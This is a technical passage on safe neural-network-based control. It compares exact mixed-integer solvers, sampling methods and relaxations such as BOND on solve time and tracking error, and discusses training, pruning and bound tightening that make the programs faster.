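| Shooting, 10,000 samples | 0.041, 0.209 s | 0.041, 1.002 s | 0.041, 0.283 s |
| Shooting, 100,000 samples | 0.012, 2.084 s | 0.012, 10.063 s | 0.012, 2.822 s |
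| Ipopt | 1.871, 0.032 s | 1.852, 0.040 s | 1.865, 0.033 s |

Ipopt was fast because it quickly got stuck in local optima. It produced smooth trajectories only after Wei and Liu added a constraint that kept the next state close to the reference, and loosening that constraint made the trajectories jagged.

The error of random shooting falls by a factor of about three for every tenfold increase in samples. This is the expected rate for two action components, because halving the distance to the nearest sample takes four times as many samples. At this rate, random shooting would need about 10¹⁷ samples and 95,000 years to match MIND's error on the smallest network.

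Such precision is of little use for control, though. The smallest network's predicted rate of change was off by 0.15 on average, which gives an error of 0.015 over a time step of 0.1. That is larger than the tracking error of shooting with 100,000 samples.

A more important advantage of exact search for safety is that it can find a small set of safe actions that random samples might miss. If 1% of the allowed actions are safe, the probability that 1,000 random samples all miss them is about 0.004%. If only 0.01% are safe, the probability is about 90%. Random sampling also cannot prove that no safe action exists, however many samples fail.

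These tasks were also easier than usual in one respect, because an action with zero tracking error always existed. The tracking error is a distance and cannot be negative, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds such an action. If the reference is out of reach, or if a safety constraint rules out every action with zero error, the solver must also prove that no better action exists than the one it has found, which is often the slower part.

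### How time grows with network size

In a second experiment, Wei and Liu varied the width and depth of the network and stopped any computation that exceeded 2 seconds, which they considered too slow for real-time control. The numbers in parentheses are the networks' average prediction errors on the vehicle.

| Units per hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.033 s (0.275) | 0.340 s (0.150) | 0.884 s (0.141) |
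| 100 | 0.098 s (0.198) | 1.654 s (0.138) | over 2 s (0.133) |
| 200 | 0.294 s (0.188) | over 2 s (0.137) | over 2 s (0.133) |
| 300 | 0.696 s (0.190) | – | – |
| 500 | over 2 s (0.168) | – | – |

The network with two hidden layers of 100 units took 1.654 seconds here but 0.838 seconds in the tracking experiment, although the architecture appears to be the same. The paper does not explain the difference. The network with three layers of 50 units was faster here, taking 0.884 seconds compared with 1.235 seconds in the tracking experiment. Each of these figures is therefore best treated as accurate only to within a factor of about two.

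Neither the number of units nor the number of possible regions predicts solve time on its own. Three layers of 50 units took longer than one layer of 300, with half as many units. A single layer of 500 units has at most about 125,000 regions and took more than 2 seconds, while two layers of 50 can have up to 1.63 million and took 0.34 seconds.

For this vehicle, large networks bring little benefit. Going from two layers of 50 units to three layers of 100 lowers the prediction error by only 11% but pushes the solve time beyond the limit. Wei and Liu argue that networks of the sizes they could solve may be enough for much more complex systems. They cite earlier work that modeled a four-legged robot with 111 state variables using 500 units per layer, and note that most of their smaller networks predicted the vehicle better than their own network with 500 units. But this comparison only ranks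 architectures on a system with four state variables, so it is weak evidence of the network size a legged robot needs.

Hu and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2024 with safety constraints added. They ran the experiments on a MacBook Pro with an Apple M2 chip and 16 GB of memory, again using CPLEX, and averaged the results over ten trajectories of about 100 steps each. All the networks had 100 units per hidden layer.

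| Task and objective | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, linear | 0.058 s | 0.255 s | 151 s |
| Collision avoidance, quadratic | 0.058 s | 0.338 s | 226 s |
| Following, linear | 0.039 s | 0.232 s | 40.4 s |
| Following, quadratic | 0.052 s | 0.267 s | 52.8 s |

Adding a third hidden layer multiplied the solve time in collision avoidance by about 600. The two-layer network ran several times faster on this laptop than on Wei and Liu's desktop. Hardware may be one reason, but the tasks also differed, and Hu and colleagues used tighter pre-activation bounds. In collision avoidance with the quadratic objective, the two-layer network's time rose from 0.338 seconds to 0.511 with plain interval arithmetic, or to 0.516 with Gurobi instead of CPLEX. Either change increased the time by about half, far less than adding a third layer did.

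Depth has a similar effect in other applications. Plate and colleagues used Gurobi to maximize one output of networks that model a chemical reactor and have 30 units per hidden layer. With ordinary training, the solver took an average of 29 seconds for four hidden layers and 729 seconds for six. For eight layers, it solved only one of five instances within two hours, even though the networks had just two inputs.

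The number of action components seems to matter less than the region count suggests. Wei and Liu write that MIND scales well with the number of state and action variables if the number of hidden units stays the same. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate reinforcement-learning method that solves a mixed-integer program over a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The median solve took 84 milliseconds for a simulated robot with 3 action components and 71 milliseconds for one with 17. The second robot had a narrower action range, which makes the program easier, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

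### What fits into a control period

Many controllers have to decide much faster than this. The quadratic-program controllers that Ames and colleagues cite had 1 to 5 milliseconds per decision, while even the smallest network in Wei and Liu's scaling table takes 33 milliseconds. The lane-keeping car of Li and colleagues had a longer time step of 0.1 seconds, which was enough on average for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units but not for one with two.

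The safety argument can itself require a short time step. The learned collision-avoidance index, for example, needs steps of about 0.01 seconds or less. The exact program took longer than this to solve for every network that Wei and Liu or Hu and colleagues timed.

Slow decisions also make the measured state outdated. A vehicle moving at speed 2 travels 0.6 during a 0.3-second solve, more than the minimum distance of 0.5 from the obstacle. The controller can compensate by predicting where the vehicle will be when the solve ends and choosing the action for that state. Nurkanović uses such a prediction to do part of the computation before the next measurement arrives. But the controller then needs an extra margin to cover prediction error.

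All the MIND times above are averages, but a real-time guarantee depends on the slowest solve, and neither paper reports a maximum. A program that averages 0.06 seconds may sometimes take much longer. The CAQL measurements varied widely, with a standard deviation of 209 milliseconds for the robot with 3 action components, two and a half times the median.

### The cost of training with an exact solver

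Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each action in each state. The agent must then find the action with the highest estimate, which is easy for a short list of actions but hard for continuous ones. Ryu and colleagues were the first to solve this step as a mixed-integer program, with the same four inequalities per ReLU unit that MIND uses. Their network predicts reward rather than the next state, and their program has no safety index and restricts actions only to fixed ranges.

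Ryu and colleagues compared the exact search with gradient ascent, which improves an action in small increments. Each exact solve with the free solver SCIP took a median of 71 to 263 milliseconds, depending on the task, while gradient ascent took about 0.1 milliseconds. To keep computation time manageable, they shortened the training episodes from 1,000 to 200 steps and kept the network small. With gradient ascent alone, they could use networks with hidden layers of up to 400 and 300 units.

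Exact search improved the results on simple tasks. For a hopping robot with a medium action range, it reached an average return of 412, compared with 342 for gradient ascent. For a humanoid robot with the wider of two action ranges, it did worse, with 460 compared with 623 for gradient ascent. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the small network was too inaccurate for the harder tasks, so finding its exact maximum made learning worse. A dynamics network carries the same risk, because an exact solver will find any action that looks safe and good only because of the network's errors.

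When an agent learns under a safety filter, solve time adds up over the training run. At 0.3 seconds per step, a million steps take about 83 hours of solver time. The same run would take 16 hours with one hidden layer of 100 units, and five to seven years with three such layers in the collision-avoidance task.

However, the solver has to run only when the policy proposes an unsafe action. If 5% of proposed actions are unsafe, the 83 hours fall to about four. The savings are likely to be smallest early in training, when the policy proposes many unsafe actions. Running several simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

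### When time runs out

A controller can give the solver a time limit and take the incumbent when the limit expires. The incumbent satisfies every constraint, including the encoded decrease condition, so under the network model it is as safe as the optimal action. However, it may track the reference less closely or change the policy's proposal more than necessary. Ryu and colleagues note that solvers often have good solutions by the time they hit a limit. The controller still needs to run the forward-pass check, as it does after a finished solve.

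If the solver runs out of time without finding a feasible solution, it has not determined whether a safe action exists. The controller then needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

The controller can make this case rarer by testing candidate actions before the search starts, such as full braking, the previous action and random actions. Any candidate that passes the check gives the solver an incumbent immediately, and a good incumbent also helps it prune. In Wei and Liu's experiment, testing 1,000 random actions took 0.02 to 0.1 seconds.

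Proving that no safe action exists is harder than finding one, because the solver has to rule out every remaining case. How long this takes depends on how tight the relaxation is. Suppose the action limits in the two-neuron program shrink to −0.4 and 0.4, so that no action satisfies the required |u| ≥ 0.5. If the solver keeps the old pre-activation bounds of −1 and 1, the relaxation still has a solution, and the search must go through all four settings and solve seven programs. If it recomputes the bounds as −0.4 and 0.4, the relaxed constraints imply z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.4, but the safety condition requires a sum of at least 0.5. The first relaxation therefore has no solution, which proves that no safe action exists.

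Wei and Liu add slack variables only after the strict program fails, but a time-out does not prove that the program is infeasible, and it leaves no time for a second solve. A controller could run both programs in parallel. The version with slack has an incumbent from the start, because any allowed action satisfies it with enough slack. If the slack reaches zero before the deadline, the action meets the strict condition. If the slack is still positive at the deadline, there may be a safe action that the solver has not found.

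## Training and compressing networks so that the program solves faster

The exact program solves quickly when few neurons are unstable and the relaxation is tight. Both conditions depend on the network's weights and pre-activation bounds, which a designer can improve before deploying the controller. The gains can be large, but few of the measurements come from controllers. Most researchers have timed solvers that minimize a test function or optimize the settings of a chemical plant.

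### Tighter bounds for an unchanged network

Tightening the bounds is the least risky way to make the program solve faster, because it leaves the network and its safe action set unchanged. Tighter dual bounds cut the solve time of Hu and colleagues' controller by about a third.

A dual bound comes from multiplying each linear inequality that describes the ReLU units by a suitable multiplier and adding the results, so that only the action and its known limits remain. The earlier proof that z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 1 worked this way. The bound still holds when the multipliers are poorly chosen, though it is loose, so the controller can compute the multipliers with a quick formula instead of searching for the best ones.

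Optimization-based tightening searches for the best bounds by solving two linear programs per neuron. It cut solve times by 43% on average across the test-function networks of Plate and colleagues. In 2026, Plate and colleagues also reported how long the tightening took. For networks with five hidden layers of 25 units, it took 1.2 seconds and cut the solve from 147 to 49 seconds. For some smaller networks whose programs already solved in 0.09 seconds, it took half a second and did not shorten the solve.

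A controller that recomputes its bounds at every step is closer to the second case. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds for the first layer, because the action components vary independently. Tightening the second layer's bounds still requires 200 linear programs, which take 0.2 seconds at one millisecond each. That is longer than the 0.17 seconds that better bounds saved in Hu and colleagues' controller. The designer can instead tighten the bounds offline for whole boxes of states and store them. Online, the controller uses the stored bounds or the interval bounds for the current state, whichever are tighter.

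Limits on the network's output, such as the decrease condition in a safe controller, can tighten the bounds further. If the linear programs that compute the bounds include this condition, the bounds need to hold only for actions that satisfy it, because the main program excludes all others. If one of these linear programs has no solution, there is no safe action.

Smaller coefficients do not always mean a tighter relaxation. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes that unit's coefficients ten times smaller. Plate and colleagues chose such factors for every unit to minimize the overall size of the weights. The bounds became 61% narrower, but solve times fell by only 6%. When the bounds come from interval arithmetic, this rescaling changes only the scale of each unit's output variable, so the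 relaxation allows the same predictions.

### Penalties during training

Training a network to have smaller weights can make the relaxation noticeably tighter, because smaller weights narrow the bounds in every layer and the effect compounds with depth. ℓ1 regularization encourages small weights by adding the sum of their absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ, to the training loss.

Plate and colleagues measured the effect on networks with two inputs, using Gurobi to find each network's minimum. The table compares networks that have each change with otherwise similar networks that lack it.

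| Change | Width of bounds | Share of stable neurons | Linear regions | Solve time | Solved within 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, λ = 10⁻⁷ | × 0.26 | +21 points | × 1.00 | × 0.28 | 287 of 360, up from 151 |
| ℓ1, λ = 10⁻⁵ | × 0.05 | +12 points | × 0.82 | × 0.11 | 352 of 360, up from 151 |
| ℓ1, λ = 10⁻³ | × 0.009 | +38 points | × 0.28 | × 0.03 | 349 of 360, up from 151 |
| Dropout, 10% | × 12.8 | −20 points | × 4.1 | × 5.8 | 146 of 240, down from 217 |
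| Optimization-based tightening | × 0.54 | +5.5 points | × 1.00 | × 0.57 | 912 of 1,080, up from 911 |

The solve-time column includes only networks that Gurobi solved both with and without the change, so it probably understates the benefit of ℓ1 regularization. Even the weakest penalty cut solve times by 72% while leaving the number of regions unchanged, which suggests that the bounds and the extra stable neurons caused the speedup. The strongest penalties made predictions worse, especially for a test function with many small bumps.

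Dropout makes the program slower to solve. It switches off random units during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. This makes the network more redundant, with wider bounds, more unstable neurons and more linear regions. These are good reasons to avoid dropout if the network will be used in a mixed-integer program.

ℓ1 regularization treats all weights alike, whatever their effect on the program. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tested penalties aimed directly at the causes of slow solves:

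- The bound-width penalty is the average distance between a neuron's lower and upper bounds. Interval arithmetic uses only sums, products and maxima, so ordinary training software can compute the gradient of this penalty.
- The stability penalty measures how far each unstable neuron is from becoming stable. A neuron with bounds −0.2 and 3 contributes 0.2, and training pushes its lower bound up toward zero.
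- The relaxation-gap penalty takes a training example, lets the binary variables be fractional, and measures how far the output can then fall below its true value. This requires solving a linear program, whose dual solution also supplies the gradient.

The next table shows results for one of Tsay's hardest cases, networks with five hidden layers of 25 units that imitate the bumpy test function. All the penalties have λ = 10⁻⁴. The last column gives the squared prediction error relative to training without a penalty, averaged over three test functions.

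| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solve time | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 s | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 123 | 89 | 1,304 s | 33 |
| bound width | 99 | 8.5 | 470 s | 0.78 |
| stability | 101 | 12.7 | 492 s | 0.80 |
| relaxation gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s | 0.90 |
| bound width and relaxation gap | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 s | 0.89 |

The gap penalty alone nearly closed the gap but left every neuron unstable, while the width penalty alone stabilized a fifth of the neurons but left a gap. Together they cut the solve time to 2.5 seconds without losing accuracy. At λ = 10⁻², they cut it further but multiplied the squared error by 43. The comparison is unfair to ℓ1 regularization because Tsay sums the ℓ1 penalty over all weights but averages the other penalties, which makes ℓ1 much stronger at the same λ. Training with the gap penalty took about 5 to 11 times as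 long as normal, which meant minutes for these small networks.

Tsay minimizes a network's single output over all its inputs, so the method would need some changes for a dynamics network. The designer can compute the bounds during training with the state fixed and only the action free, as the controller does. For networks with several outputs, Tsay suggests penalizing the gap for randomly weighted sums of the outputs. A safe controller depends mainly on one weighted sum, the ∇φ(x)·f in the linearized decrease condition, so the gradient of φ would be a natural choice of weights. Tsay's experiments do not cover this use.

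### Pruning and region reduction

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network, usually the smallest ones, and then retrains the rest. Removing a neuron also removes its binary variable. Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that setting weights to zero never widens the bounds from interval arithmetic as long as the other weights stay fixed. Retraining could widen them, but in their experiments the bounds stayed narrower than before pruning.

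Removing one of a neuron's inputs can make a stable neuron unstable, even though it narrows the neuron's bounds. Suppose a neuron computes v₁ − v₂ + 0.5 before the ReLU, where v₁ lies between 2 and 3 and v₂ between 0 and 1. Its bounds are 1.5 and 3.5, so it is always on. If v₁ is removed, the bounds become −0.5 and 0.5. They are half as far apart, but the neuron now needs a binary variable because its value can be positive or negative.

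Lastrucci and colleagues compared more than 1,000 pruned and unpruned networks that imitated a test function or a chemical reactor system, and found that pruning cut solve times by a factor of 10 to 10,000. Their largest networks had about 200,000 parameters, and before pruning the solver mostly failed to finish within the two-hour limit on them. Their smallest networks were close in size to a vehicle model with two hidden layers of 100 units, which has about 11,000 parameters. For networks of that size, pruning sped up the solver by a factor of 10 to 1,000 on the test function and about 10 on the reactor system. Narrow, deep networks lost the most accuracy. In the worst case, removing 99% of the weights raised the average percentage error by 70 points.

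Plate and colleagues developed a gentler method meant to reduce the number of linear regions. They run many sample inputs through the trained network and look for neurons that are off for at least 90% of them. If a small change to such a neuron's constant switches it off for all the samples, they make the change and delete the neuron. They similarly adjust neurons that are almost always on and fix their binary variables at 1. They also merge neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional. After each change, they adjust the next layer's constants to cancel the average error.

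The test case was a model of aviation-fuel production with three embedded networks. When the original networks had been trained with ℓ1 regularization, the method cut computing time by about 40% for networks with one hidden layer and 50% for networks with two. The cost of the solutions was on average within 1% of the reference cost.

Two of the fuel-production problems, however, had no solution with the compressed networks. The likely cause is a network that predicts the shares of different hydrocarbons, which must add up to 1. The model computes the last share as the remainder, so slight overestimates of the others can make it negative. Compression errors can also make a safety constraint impossible to satisfy, so that a controller finds no safe action even though the original network allows one. Errors are worse when they make the controller accept an action that the original network predicts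 to be unsafe.

Region reduction took only a few seconds for most networks. Distillation, which trains a smaller network from scratch to imitate the original, took much longer. On a test function, distillation took 765 seconds but produced a more accurate network, and the program then solved in 21 seconds, compared with 49 after region reduction and 147 with the original network. Region reduction was the better choice if the solver had to run only once. The longer training may be worthwhile for control, because a controller solves a program with the same network thousands of times.

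### Sparse models for robot control

In *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compressed dynamics networks specifically for control. They noticed that a neuron's binary variable can be eliminated either by removing the neuron or by replacing max{0, a} with a. With the replacement, the neuron can still pass information to the next layer.

One training method learns whether to keep each neuron's ReLU, replace it with the identity, or replace it with zero. It gives each option a probability and adjusts the probabilities along with the weights, with a penalty for keeping the ReLU. It then locks in the clearest choices, continues training, and repeats the process with fewer ReLUs allowed each time. This produces a series of models, and the designer can pick the simplest one that controls the robot well. On two artificial systems made of four affine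 pieces, the method found accurate models with only two ReLUs.

The tests also included pushing and sorting objects and shaping a rope. Removing most of the ReLUs increased the prediction error only slightly. When planning several steps ahead, the mixed-integer program consistently found better plans than a common sampling method that used the same models. With feedback from the environment, the controllers outperformed existing reinforcement-learning methods in simulation and on real robots. These results are direct evidence that a simpler model can improve control, but the programs minimized a task objective and had no safety condition.

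Pre-activation bounds estimated from data can also cause problems in a safe controller. Liu and colleagues take the bounds from the values that occur when they run the recorded data through the network, so a new action can produce values outside them. If the neuron has a binary variable, the program rejects such an action, and may therefore miss the best action or the only safe one. If the program omits the binary variable because the neuron was on throughout the data, it can predict a wrong next state. Omitting the variable is justified only when proven bounds show that the neuron is always on.

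### Branching on actions instead of neurons

A search can branch on the actions instead of the binary variables. *BaB-ND* (Shen et al., 2025) plans robot movements by repeatedly splitting the range of allowed actions into smaller boxes. For each box, it estimates the lowest cost that any action in it can achieve, and discards the box if that estimate is higher than the cost of the best plan so far. A GPU processes many boxes at once.

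In a small box of inputs, few neurons can switch on or off, so the network is nearly affine. The number of dimensions to split depends on the number of action components and the planning horizon, not on the size of the network. Across 36 settings, a standard mixed-integer program found the optimal solution in 6, a suboptimal one in 3, and none within 300 seconds in the other 27. BaB-ND handled networks with more than 500,000 parameters and a horizon of 20 steps.

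BaB-ND gains this speed by giving up the proof that its chosen action is the best one. Guaranteed bounds become very loose over long horizons, so it estimates the lowest cost in each box partly from sampled actions. These estimates are not sound, meaning that the true lowest cost can be lower than the estimate, so the search can discard a box that contains the best action.

The two-neuron program solved by hand earlier, where the next state is 0.5 − |u| and must be at most 0, shows the risk. Suppose the search samples the actions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45 from the box between 0 and 0.52. The lowest next state among them is 0.05, so a search relying on these samples would mark the whole box as unsafe, although every action from 0.5 to 0.52 is safe. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.02 on the next state, so a search using that bound would keep the box.

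A controller can still use a forward pass to check whether an action it finds is safe according to the network. But it can no longer conclude that no safe action exists when the search fails, or that the action is the best one when the search succeeds. Sound bounds may be practical to compute for a controller that plans one step ahead with two action components, because they don't loosen over a long horizon.

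### Checking a compressed network

Removing neurons or ReLUs from a trained network changes the model, even if its average error barely changes. The designer has to measure its prediction error again and test whether the safety index still leaves a safe action at every state. It is therefore best to compress the network before synthesizing the index. This may also speed up the synthesis, which has to test tens of thousands of states.

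If the original network already has an index, the designer can try to keep it. As with a retrained network, this works if every state has an action with a margin of at least kΔdt, where Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. For the learned collision-avoidance index with dt = 0.1, the margin must be at least 0.04 when Δ is 0.1.

Δ cannot be obtained from average errors. In one of Plate and colleagues' tests, region reduction raised the average error on a test function from 0.023 to 0.101 and barely changed the minimum that the solver found, but neither result bounds the error at other inputs. Deleting a neuron that is off for 96% of the samples may cause a large error on the remaining 4%, and a dynamics network may need such neurons to represent rare, dangerous situations. Computing Δ exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program that contains both networks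 and lets the state vary, which can be harder than solving the problem that compression was meant to avoid.

A safeguard that takes less computation is to keep the original network for the final check. Lastrucci and colleagues describe work on network verification in which a solver searches a pruned network and then transfers its solutions to the original. A controller can likewise solve the program with the small network and run the forward-pass check with the large one. Any action it accepts is then safe according to the more accurate model. But if the small network's program has no solution, a safe action may still exist under the original network.

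## Replacing the exact network by a relaxation

Compression shrinks the mixed-integer program but still leaves binary variables in it. A relaxation removes them by replacing the exact relation between a ReLU unit's input and output with a larger set that is easier to search. The problem becomes an ordinary linear or quadratic program, but it also allows predictions that the network would never make. Whether the chosen action is still safe depends on how the safety condition applies to those predictions.

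### The triangle relaxation

The simplest relaxation comes straight from the big-M encoding. Take a unit with pre-activation a between l < 0 and h > 0, and let δ take any value from 0 to 1, as a solver does at the start of branch and bound. The constraint z ≤ hδ then requires δ ≥ z/h, and the constraint z ≤ a − l(1 − δ) requires δ ≤ 1 − (z − a)/(−l). Some δ satisfies both exactly when

z/h ≤ 1 − (z − a)/(−l).

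Multiplying by −lh and collecting the terms in z gives

z ≤ h(a − l)/(h − l),

so δ drops out. This upper limit is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (h, h). Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, it encloses a triangle whose two lower edges are the true ReLU function.

The error is largest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −lh/(h − l). With bounds of −1 and 1, that is 0.5. The triangle's area is −lh/2, so halving both bounds cuts the area to a quarter. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and h, so any tighter relaxation of a single unit must be non-convex.

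### One safe prediction or all of them

For a given state and action, the network makes one prediction, while the relaxation allows a set of predictions that includes the network's. The controller can require either that at least one prediction in this set satisfies the decrease condition or that all of them do.

Letting δ be fractional in the exact program gives the some-point condition, because the solver may then choose the unit outputs z as well as the action. This can let an unsafe action through, as the two-neuron program solved by hand earlier shows. There, the network is f = 0.5 − max{0, u} − max{0, −u}, the state is 0, the next state must be at most 0, and the policy proposes u = 0.2. The triangle allows z₁ up to (1 + u)/2 = 0.6 and z₂ up to (1 − u)/2 = 0.4, so their sum can be as large as 1, although the true sum is 0.2. The solver needs a sum of only 0.5 to reach x′ = 0, so it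 accepts u = 0.2 unchanged, even though the network predicts an unsafe next state of 0.3.

The upper limits add up to 1 for every u, so in this example the some-point condition accepts every action between −1 and 1 and does not restrict the controller.

Relaxations are well regarded in network verification because a verifier searches for a failure. A relaxation allows every prediction the network can make, plus others, so if this larger set contains no failure, the network has none. But a controller searches for a safe action, and finding a safe prediction in the larger set does not prove that the network's own prediction for that action is safe.

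Any action that passes the every-point condition is safe, because the network's prediction is one of those the condition covers. This makes the condition sound for choosing actions, but it is also conservative, since it can reject a safe action because of an unsafe prediction that the network would never make. Every safe action passes the some-point condition, so the safe action set lies between the sets of actions that pass the two conditions.

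A controller can therefore first solve a program with the every-point condition. If it finds an action, that action is safe according to the network. If a program with the some-point condition has no solution, no safe action exists. The controller needs the binary variables only when neither test gives an answer, or when it wants the best safe action rather than any safe one.

### Writing "every" as a linear constraint

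For a fixed action, finding the worst prediction in the relaxed set is a linear program. Searching for the action as well is harder, because the set of actions that pass may not be convex. In the example, the triangle's lower edges are exact, so the worst allowed next state is 0.5 − |u|. Requiring every point in the relaxed set to be safe then accepts exactly the safe actions, |u| ≥ 0.5, but these form two separate intervals, which a linear program cannot represent.

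Bound propagation avoids this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower bound z ≥ sa, where the slope s can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier it describes works backward from the network's output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.

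In the two-neuron network, the lower lines give z₁ ≥ s₁u and z₂ ≥ −s₂u, and therefore

x′ ≤ 0.5 − (s₁ − s₂)u.

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 0 guarantees safety. Which actions pass depends on the slopes:

| s₁ | s₂ | Upper bound on x′ | Accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 − u | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.8u | 0.625 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 + u | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0 or 1 | same as s₁ | 0.5 | none |

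With the state known, bound propagation turns the linearized decrease condition into a single linear inequality on the action, just as when the dynamics are affine in the action. A proposed action can then be corrected by solving a tiny quadratic program in u alone. But the inequality can keep at most one of the two safe pieces, and with poorly chosen slopes it excludes both. Both units in this example have bounds of −1 and 1, so any rule that picks slopes from the bounds alone gives them the same slopes, and the resulting inequality accepts no action. Trying every combination of slopes 0 and 1 would find both pieces, but there are as many combinations as settings of the binary variables.

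Splitting the action range, as BaB-ND does, works better. On the half from 0 to 1, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the bounds are exact and the accepted actions are those from 0.5 to 1. On the half from −1 to 0, the accepted actions are those from −1 to −0.5. The controller can solve one small program per part and keep the best result. Li, Zhong and colleagues' verifier can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. Their tutorial includes a one-step control problem with a safety limit on the next state.

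Splitting also helps when the safety condition depends on the upper lines, which are never exact for an unstable neuron. Reversing the signs in the example gives f = −0.5 + max{0, u} + max{0, −u}, so every action with |u| ≤ 0.5 is now safe. But the upper lines add up to 1 for every u, so they only guarantee x′ ≤ 0.5, and the every-point condition rejects all actions. If the controller considers only actions from −0.5 to 0.5, the pre-activation bounds shrink, the upper lines add up to 0.5, and every action in that range passes.

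### BOND

BOND, the method of Hu and colleagues, applies an every-point condition to the tracking problem of MIND-SIS. Its name stands for Bernstein over-approximated neural dynamics. Instead of a straight line, it can use a curved upper limit, a Bernstein polynomial, for each ReLU unit. Let t = (a − l)/(h − l), which rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from l to h. The limits of degree 1 and 2 are

z ≤ ht  and  z ≤ 2t(1 − t)·max{0, (l + h)/2} + ht².

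The degree-1 limit is the top edge of the triangle. The degree-2 limit is a weighted average of the ReLU's values at l, the midpoint and h, with weights (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t². The weights add up to 1, and averaging the three points themselves with these weights gives a. Because the ReLU is convex, the degree-2 limit never falls below max{0, a}, so it is valid.

With bounds of −1 and 1, the degree-2 limit is (a + 1)²/4. This lowers the largest output allowed at a = 0 from 0.5 to 0.25, and the area between the limit and the true function from 1/2 to 1/6. However, every action in the two-neuron example still satisfies the some-point condition, because the two limits add up to (1 + u²)/2, which is never less than the required 0.5.

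The degree-2 limit makes the feasible set non-convex because it is tighter than the triangle. The degree-1 program is a linear or quadratic program that standard solvers can solve to optimality. The degree-2 program needs either a much slower global search or a local solver that may stop at a poor solution.

BOND's offline part computes a worst-case safety index. It uses the same formula and the same kind of evolutionary search as MIND-SIS, but an action counts as safe only if the decrease condition holds for every output the relaxation allows. Because of this stricter test, the synthesis took about four times as long as for the ordinary index.

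Hu and colleagues' version of the lemma that extends the test from sampled states to all states requires a margin of at least 2kΔdt, where k is the index's Lipschitz constant and Δ is now the largest distance between the network's output and a relaxed one. The index can fall by at most kMdt per step, where M is the state's maximum speed. So no state on the boundary can meet the requirement unless Δ is below M/2, however many states the designer samples. For the simulated vehicle, M/2 is about 2.75 when M is taken over all states and actions. Δ could exceed that limit if the network is wide or deep.

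Online, the controller minimizes ‖x′ − x_ref‖ subject to

- the action limits, the weighted sums and x′ = x + f dt, as in the exact program
- z ≥ a, z ≥ 0 and the Bernstein limit on z for each unit
- φ̄(x, u) ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt} − ζ (worst-case decrease condition).

Here φ̄(x, u) is the largest value of the linearized index for action u over all outputs the relaxation allows, and ζ covers the Taylor remainder.

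The safety constraint covers every prediction the relaxation allows, but the objective uses only one, which the solver chooses. The solver therefore tends to choose a predicted next state closer to the reference than the real one will be. In the two-neuron example with a reference of 0, the relaxed program computes zero tracking error even for u = 0, which actually leads to a next state of 0.5. Such errors hurt tracking but not safety, as long as the safety constraint covers every allowed prediction.

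### Speed and tracking error

Hu and colleagues compared BOND with MIND-SIS on the vehicle. The table shows their results for collision avoidance with 100 units per hidden layer. The error is the average distance per step between the imagined next state and the one the vehicle reached. MIND-SIS had an error of about 10⁻⁹. The linear and quadratic objectives measure distance differently, so their errors are not directly comparable.

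| Objective | Hidden layers | Degree 1: time | Speed-up | Error | Degree 2: time | Speed-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1 | 0.0031 s | 19 | 0.106 | 0.030 s | 2.0 | 0.067 |
| linear | 2 | 0.0080 s | 32 | 0.094 | 0.716 s | 0.36 | 0.030 |
| linear | 3 | 0.028 s | 5,400 | 0.091 | 2.76 s | 55 | 0.076 |
| quadratic | 1 | 0.0085 s | 6.8 | 0.044 | 0.019 s | 3.0 | 0.026 |
| quadratic | 2 | 0.022 s | 15 | 0.034 | 0.577 s | 0.59 | 0.019 |
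| quadratic | 3 | 0.211 s | 1,070 | 0.040 | 2.05 s | 110 | 0.027 |

The paper's headline claim is that BOND runs 10 to 100 times faster than the mixed-integer program. Only 10 of the 24 comparisons across both tasks fall in that range. Four exceed it, one of them by a factor of more than 50. The other ten fall below it, and in four of these BOND was slower than the exact program. All four used the degree-2 limit with two hidden layers, where the exact program took only about a third of a second or less.

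The degree-1 version was faster in every comparison, and its advantage matters most for deep networks. It made three hidden layers usable for collision avoidance, where the exact program took minutes. In the following task, the same networks took about 0.45 seconds, too slow for a 0.1-second step. Only the degree-1 version with one hidden layer, or with two hidden layers and a linear objective, averaged less than the 0.01 seconds that the learned collision index requires.

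The relaxation is faster but less precise. BOND's errors of 0.02 to 0.12 are larger than the modeling error of Wei and Liu's networks of similar size, which was about 0.015 per step. Doubling the network's width increased BOND's errors, because the error grows with the number of relaxed units. Computing time rose only about linearly.

Solver choice affected solve time far more for degree 2 than for degree 1. With two hidden layers and a quadratic objective, CPLEX solved the degree-1 program for collision avoidance in 0.022 seconds, Gurobi in 0.057 and Ipopt in 0.338. For degree 2, CPLEX could not handle the non-convex constraints, and Gurobi took 529 seconds. Ipopt took only 0.577 seconds because it searches only for a local solution.

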